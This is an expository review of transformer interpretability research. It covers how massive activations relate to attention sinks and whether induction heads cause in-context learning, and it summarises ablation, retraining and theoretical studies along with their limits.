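No experiment is needed for one of the links. Let M be the squared length of the first token's representation and R the total of the squared lengths of all the others. To measure compression, one finds the direction that captures the most squared length over all tokens, and calls that amount σ₁². The best direction must capture at least as much as the direction of the first token does. That direction captures all of M and some fraction α of R, so

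$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \text{and its share of the total is at least}\quad \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's representation has length 100 while the other 99 each have length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 99. Even if α is zero, a single direction captures at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%, of the total.

A massive activation at one token therefore guarantees compression by this measure in any network, trained or not, so the correlation of -0.9 largely reflects the overlap between the two measures. The calculation also shows that this compression need not imply much about the other 99 tokens, because their representations could point in any direction and the result would still be 99%.

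The implication runs only one way. If all the representations pointed in nearly the same direction, they would be compressed without any massive activation.

### Removing massive activations from a trained model

The link with attention sinks does need an experiment. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated a source of massive activations in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, adds to the first token.

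The first token's representation then stayed within twice the size of the others instead of growing at least a hundredfold. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In the affected layers, the share of heads that gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the first token fell from its normal 85% to 100% to zero. So in this trained model, the sinks depend on something the feed-forward block writes to the first token.

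It is less certain that they depend on its size. Before each attention block, these models normalise every token's representation:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where d is the number of entries in h. After this step, all representations have the same length, and only their directions differ. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that most interventions on trained models change size and direction together, which makes the mechanism hard to isolate.

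A more precise edit had a smaller effect. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one entry in the first token's representation that controls whether massive activations form in a smaller Llama model. Changing this entry from its normal value of 8.81 to -7.5 or below eliminated the massive activations, but average attention to the first token in the next layer fell only from 0.89 to about 0.46. This doesn't contradict the Llama 3 8B result, because the models and measures differ, but massive activations evidently weren't the only source of the attention sink.

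### Retraining without massive activations

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that give the first token a large part of their attention.

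| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
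| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

(A head compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide where to attend.)

The changes to normalisation left the sinks mostly intact while shrinking the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40. Computing the loss only at later positions reduced the sink ratio by more than two-thirds, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sinks and large activations can therefore each occur largely without the other. Perplexity hardly changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

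Sun and colleagues also explain why the two usually occur together. For example, two tokens with the representations (1000, 3, -2, 1) and (1000, -1, 4, 2) both become almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0) after normalisation. A massive activation erases most of what distinguishes one token from another and leaves a nearly constant vector. A head can easily learn to attend to a vector that is the same in every text.

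Once the vector is nearly constant, further growth in the activation barely changes it. Replacing 1,000 with 10,000 in the example would again give almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). Consistent with this, when Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 but the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

### Why both results can hold

Ablation and retraining seem to disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks, but they hold different things fixed. Let S(m, θ) be the strength of the sinks in a network with massive activations of size m and weights θ. The ablation sets m to zero and keeps the trained weights:

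$$S(0, \theta_{\text{standard}}) \approx 0$$

Retraining removes most of m too, but the network then learns different weights:

$$S(\text{small}, \theta_{\text{retrained}}) \approx S(\text{large}, \theta_{\text{standard}})$$

Both results can be true because the two models have different weights. A standard model learns to build its sinks from massive activations, so removing those activations leaves its heads without the signal they use. A model trained without massive activations learns to recognise the first token in some other way.

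Each result supports a narrower claim than its paper sometimes makes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which fits the trained Llama model but not every transformer. Sun and colleagues call the overlap between the two incidental, which is reasonable for transformers in general. But someone who relies on that description and removes massive activations from an existing model could destroy its sinks.

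### The effect depends on the model

The ablation result doesn't always hold, even in standard trained models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (July 2026), Li took the three channels (positions in the list of numbers) with the most massive activations in each of three models and set them to zero or to their typical value at every layer.

| Model | Attention to the first token, before and after | Loss, before and after |
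|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

The intervention removed the sink only in Llama. Li concludes that whether massive activations cause sinks depends on the architecture. Llama uses the normalisation formula given above, while the other two models use an older version that also subtracts the average. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the models also differ in size, training data and how they encode word order, so comparing three models can't show which difference matters.

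The intervention also severely damaged the model. Its loss was 14.1, worse than the 11.8 (ln 128,256) it would get by assigning equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The sink may have disappeared simply because the model no longer worked.

Two observations count against this. GPT-2 and Pythia also broke down badly but kept their attention sinks. In Llama, heads' attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed, so the intervention did not scramble attention indiscriminately.

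Changing three random channels barely affected loss, raising it by 0.18 at most. This control is weaker than it looks because ordinary channels hold much smaller values, so changing them disturbs the model far less. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) also cites earlier work in which suppressing massive activations did not harm every model.

The result for Pythia may also depend on the checkpoint. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed the same three channels from Pythia-410M at step 16,000. Attention to the sink fell by 0.08, whereas in Li's test of the finished model it rose by 0.07. The two studies used different procedures, so further training may not explain the difference in sign. At step 16,000, removing any one of the surviving channels lowered attention to the sink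 by only 0.004 to 0.015, so the three channels evidently serve much the same function.

### Do sinks cause massive activations?

Normalisation leaves attention with only the directions of activations, so it is puzzling that networks learn such extreme sizes. Chen, Lin and Yao propose that sinks lead to massive activations, and that size matters for the gradients, the error signals that flow backwards through the network during training.

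A head carries information from earlier tokens in proportion to its attention, and gradients return in the same proportions. If token t gives token s the attention share a_ts, then the gradient for the information carried from s is

$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where g_t is the gradient arriving from token t. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each send back a gradient of 1 in the same direction. A sink that gets half of their attention receives 500, while a token that gets a thousandth of it receives 1. In real models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

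The gradient then passes back through the normalisation step, which divides it roughly by the size of the token's representation, so a representation 100 times larger passes back a gradient about 100 times smaller. A massive activation can therefore reduce how much of the gradient accumulated at a sink reaches the earlier layers.

To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with a modification that weakens gradients along this route. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control that altered only the backward pass. This control is especially informative because it changes far less than replacing the normalisation does.

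The ablation tests how a finished network computes, while the gradient experiment examines how training produced its weights. Massive activations can therefore sustain sinks in a trained Llama model even if sinks helped produce those activations during training.

Other interventions are less able to show which quantity causes the other. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding a gate to the attention output in Pythia-410M reduces attention sinks, gradient concentration and massive activations all at once. One would expect this result whichever of the three came first.

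One result from Sun and colleagues doesn't fit the gradient account easily. When they computed the loss only at later positions, sinks became rarer but massive activations grew tenfold. The sink ratio counts only heads above a threshold, so the remaining heads might still have concentrated large gradients on the first token. Measuring those gradients in the same models would show whether they did.

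### What sets their size

The gradient account explains why a large representation is useful, but not why it stops growing. McClendon and colleagues reported in October 2026 that weight decay plays a large part in stopping it. They continued training a 51-million-weight model from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The typical size of activations at the sink token kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Both continuations started from the same checkpoint, so earlier differences between runs can't explain the result. However, the result concerns the typical activation, and the massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate.

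Their model of the peak balances growth against decay. If m is the size of the massive activation, weight decay of strength λ pulls it down in proportion to λm. Suppose the push from training weakens as c/m, for some constant c. Growth stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

Quadrupling weight decay should then halve the peak. The measured peaks follow this rule closely, but the researchers chose the form c/m to fit those peaks, so the fit does not independently test the rule.

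McClendon and colleagues also combined ablation with further training. They set the weights that produce the massive activation to zero and resumed training, and the activation returned within a few hundred steps. When they doubled those weights during the later decline, further training reduced the activation again. Ablation without further training can't reveal this kind of compensation.

Massive activations can also form in a new place when a network's design changes. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the idea that they arise because a transformer uses the same list of numbers for intermediate work and for its answer. Vemula gave small language models a separate, protected list for the answer, and massive activations formed there instead. Vemula takes this as a sign that they have a function. But the models of Sun and colleagues did well with much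 smaller activations, so Vemula's result may only show that the new design didn't remove their cause.

Chance seems to largely determine which channels carry the massive activations. Three runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds shared none of their top three channels. In one run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000, while a channel that ranked fourth later collapsed. McClendon and colleagues tested several explanations for why only some large channels survive, including differences in their gradients, but none accounted for it.

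## Did induction heads cause in-context learning?

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that language models abruptly develop induction heads and in-context learning during the same short stretch of training. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, and in-context learning is the ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the text. The researchers proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. Others have since tested this idea with ablations, training-time interventions and mathematical proofs, and their results support it for some models and some kinds of in-context learning but not for others.

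### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads "Mr Tanaka sat down. Then Mr" and has to predict the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can together produce "Tanaka":

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token's representation some information about the token before it. "Tanaka" then carries a record that "Mr" preceded it.
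2. When the model processes the second "Mr", the induction head looks for a token with a record of "Mr", and so attends to "Tanaka".
3. The induction head copies "Tanaka" towards the output, which raises its probability.

The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

To find induction heads, the researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to predict that token next (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from phrases it saw in training.

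### Measuring in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier late tokens are to predict than early ones:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here L₅₀₀ is the average loss on the 500th token of a text and L₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th. If L₅₀₀ is 2.6 and L₅₀ is 3.0, the score is -0.4, which corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

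Most researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean few-shot learning. The prompt contains several solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the model has to solve a new one. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss-based score because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it turned out to behave quite differently from few-shot performance.

### Two abrupt changes at once

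The study covers 34 transformers, each trained once, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights. In models with at least two layers, the gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. During the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

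The changes in individual predictions also fit the induction-head explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after its earlier appearances. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues cautioned that a "shared latent variable" might explain the coincidence. For example, the models might learn at this point to pass information from one layer to another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

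They also acknowledged having few checkpoints for their large models. These were saved at doubling intervals, so for four of the six models in that series, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window. It is impossible to tell from these data whether the heads or the in-context learning came first.

The learning-rate schedule is a less likely common cause. In the small models, the learning rate stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change occurred between 1 and 3 billion tokens. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change.

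### Making induction heads easier to form

If induction heads cause the improvement, making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the keys, which a head uses to decide where to attend. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

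The model learns α, and σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. When the share is near 0, a head can find the token that followed an earlier "Mr" without relying on another layer.

With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence about the heads' formation, which ablating a finished model can't provide. The one-layer result also counts against the suggestion that a general ability to combine layers explains the improvement, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

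But smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs to know which token came before another, not just induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they consider the experiment weak evidence about large models.

### Removing induction heads

The same study includes more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in small models. In models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers had no ablations for their large models. They rated their evidence as follows:

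| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also presents the case that induction heads cause in-context learning as stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. After the phase change, the loss on the 500th token stays about 0.4 nats below the loss on the 50th. But the loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so later mechanisms may be needed just to keep that gap constant.

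*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) repeated the ablation in small public models. In OPT-125M and two Pythia models, removing the top induction head reduced a measure of in-context copying more than removing random heads did. The effect was weak or undetectable in GPT-2 models. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Across eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but the rank correlation of 0.57 was not significant (p = 0.139).

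### Why the circuit appears abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the circuit forms in a two-layer network with eight heads per layer. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network couldn't memorise them.

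For a while, the network picked one of the two labels in its context and was right half the time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. In the trained network, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy to about 98%, while removing any other single second-layer head made almost no difference. Removing every second-layer head except the strongest also gave about 98%.

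The researchers then retrained the network with just one working head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly. So no particular head was necessary for the ability to develop, and the extra heads mainly sped up learning.

To find out why the improvement was so sudden, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They made part of the circuit work perfectly from the first step of training and watched the network learn the rest.

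| Part supplied from the start | Part left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token information | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token information and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token information and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
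| Previous-token information and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Each part is easy to learn when the others already work. A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows why. Suppose the strengths of the three parts are a, b and c, and the network succeeds when their product is 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, *a* grows at a rate of 0.01. If *a* starts at 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, *a* grows at a rate of 0.9, which is 90 times as fast. In ordinary training, all three stay weak for a long time and then strengthen one another, which produces the plateau and the sudden drop.

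This is a problem for anyone who infers causes from curves that rise together. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from ordinary training, supplied perfect matching at each one and measured the loss. In this test, copying seemed to emerge abruptly, although it developed smoothly when perfect matching was available throughout training. The abruptness arose because copying depended on the other parts, and testing it at successive checkpoints did not reveal that dependence.

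### Three numbers are enough

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a similar task mathematically. Their simplified transformer has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each input vector, or 114,688 weights when D is 64. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe any change training can make to these weights.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, corresponding to the three steps of an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the three developed almost as before, even slightly faster, so nothing else in this network needs to develop for the induction head to form. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each update uses the entire data distribution, but ordinary training also produced weights with the predicted structure.

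They also proved the order in which the three numbers grow, under further assumptions about the inputs. The steps emerge in reverse:

- An untrained head attends equally to everything, so what it retrieves contains a little of the right label. The network first learns to output this, in a time proportional to the number of item-label pairs, N.
- The network can then benefit from matching the query to the right label. The signal for this is much weaker, so it takes a time proportional to N².
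- Once the other two steps work, there is a strong incentive to attend to the previous token, and that step follows quickly.

Doubling a long list of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time until the induction head forms. The first step of the computation develops last, so a researcher who expected the steps to develop in the order the network uses them would get the order backwards.

These two studies are strong evidence that the circuit causes in-context learning in small networks. But their tasks require matching and copying, so the results can't show how much of a language model's in-context learning works that way.

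### Heads that encode the task

A language model can also solve few-shot problems with function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task, such as "give the capital". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified these heads by their effect on the answer and found that some of them in GPT-J were also induction heads, while others showed no induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

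Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer, "Cairo", rose:

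$$S = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{head's output replaced}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

Few heads were in the top 2% for both function-vector score and induction score. The two groups had no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15% overlap in the others. But the scores were related, since top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

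This relation made a simple ablation misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

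The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers, but select induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The advantage can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

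The result was different for the loss-based measure. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. So Olsson and colleagues could be largely right about the loss-based measure, which is the one they used, even if they are wrong about few-shot learning.

### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

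Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction heads may account for the early improvement. A competing explanation is that the heads whose induction scores fall perform several operations at once, and the scores fall only because the heads' attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely,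 because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter for few-shot learning.

Watching heads change can't show whether the induction stage was necessary, so Yin and Steinhardt proposed suppressing induction heads during training.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to that one. They trained a model with a billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens but excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated pair. If "Mr Tanaka" had already occurred in the text, the loss did not count the model's prediction of "Tanaka" after another "Mr". This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

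The researchers tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks whose answers generally require more than copying, such as naming capitals or translating words. In some tasks the right answer could still appear among the examples, so they also tested prompts that left it out.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
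| Heads that ever exceeded 80% prefix matching, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Few-shot accuracy, step 19,900 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded, step 19,900 | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the answer was excluded, both models began to improve at similar times. Function-vector heads also formed without the usual abrupt appearance of induction heads and still mattered for few-shot learning.

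As a control, Şahin and colleagues removed the same number of tokens at random. Accuracy on repeated tokens at step 5,000 was 93.5%, almost the same as with ordinary training, so the loss of copying came from which tokens they removed, not how many.

The higher accuracy with excluded answers is harder to interpret. When a word repeats, the next token counts towards the loss only if it differs from every token that followed the word earlier. Copying is always wrong for the tokens that count, so the model learns to avoid it. That habit helps when the right answer never appears among the prompt's examples, and it could explain some of the 7-point advantage without the model understanding the tasks any better.

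The intervention also didn't eliminate induction. At the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was about two-thirds lower than with ordinary training, so weak induction heads might still have helped other mechanisms to form. A stricter version of the method, which also left out near-repetitions, reduced copying by 89%. With the answer excluded, that model and the ordinary one differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter model still did better on 16 of them. The main comparison used one seed, but two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

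### What the original score measured

Şahin and colleagues also calculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying. In the ordinary model, the sudden improvement disappeared. So most of the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed was probably due to models learning to copy.

Copying alone could produce such a change. Suppose a model can copy 30% of tokens at position 500 but only 5% at position 50, because less text has come before. If learning to copy lowers the loss on each of these tokens by 1, the gain rises by 0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25. This is roughly the rise that Olsson and colleagues observed, and it requires no improvement on other tokens. The internal quantity measures a mechanism for copying, and the measured output depends heavily on how well the model copies, so the two overlap.

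Olsson and colleagues also considered a broader kind of induction, in which a head matches similar words instead of identical ones. They found one head that matched words across English, French and German and also passed their test on random tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have separate concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or meanings and are responsible for word-level translation. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. This broader kind of induction may matter much more for few-shot learning, but tests with random tokens can miss the heads responsible.

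Some in-context abilities develop far later than induction heads. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined made-up word endings in a prompt, such as "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many", and asked models for a combination that the prompt hadn't shown. A model could combine the definitions correctly or copy the wrong ending from a similar example. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the similar example did between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion.

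Yang and colleagues also tested whether copying was holding this ability back. In a smaller model, they penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads put almost no attention on the misleading ending. The model still never produced the right form. Models did learn to produce it when trained on documents that defined endings and then prompted for them.

### In-context learning can fade

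A mechanism that causes in-context learning to appear may not sustain it. In a small image-labelling task, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that in-context learning emerged and then disappeared as the network came to rely on associations stored in its weights. The decline occurred even when the context always contained the information needed to answer, and the training loss kept falling throughout. Earlier researchers missed the decline because they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

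The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still use the context in part. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that eventually stored each image's label in its weights and used the context only to identify which labels were available. This strategy and in-context learning coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network shifted towards using the stored labels.

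In-context learning doesn't always fade. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks trained on few different tasks memorised them immediately, those trained on a moderate number learned in context and then lost the ability, and those trained on very many often kept generalising. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept rising until the end of training, while induction scores levelled off or declined slightly. The close match between the two curves therefore holds mostly in early training.

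### Which causal claims survive?

"Induction heads cause in-context learning" combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models | Well supported by ablations and by analysis of the circuit |
| Their formation causes the sudden rise in the original score | Well supported in small models and likely in larger ones |
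| They produce most few-shot learning in large trained models | Probably false for heads that copy exact tokens |
| Few-shot learning of abstract tasks requires their abrupt formation | Contradicted by training at 1 and 2.8 billion weights |
| They help function-vector heads to develop | Unresolved |

The second verdict is less certain for larger models because Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for all copying, not just copying by induction heads. Induction heads became fewer and weaker, and the sudden rise in the score disappeared. This would happen whether induction heads cause the rise on their own or together with other copying mechanisms.

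Researchers could test the last claim by continuing training twice from a checkpoint just before induction heads form. They would block prefix matching in one run and an unrelated attention pattern in the other, while still rewarding correct predictions of repeated text in both. If function-vector heads formed later or more weakly without prefix matching, induction would be helping them form. If they formed just as early and as strongly in both runs, induction would be a stage that these heads usually pass through but don't need.
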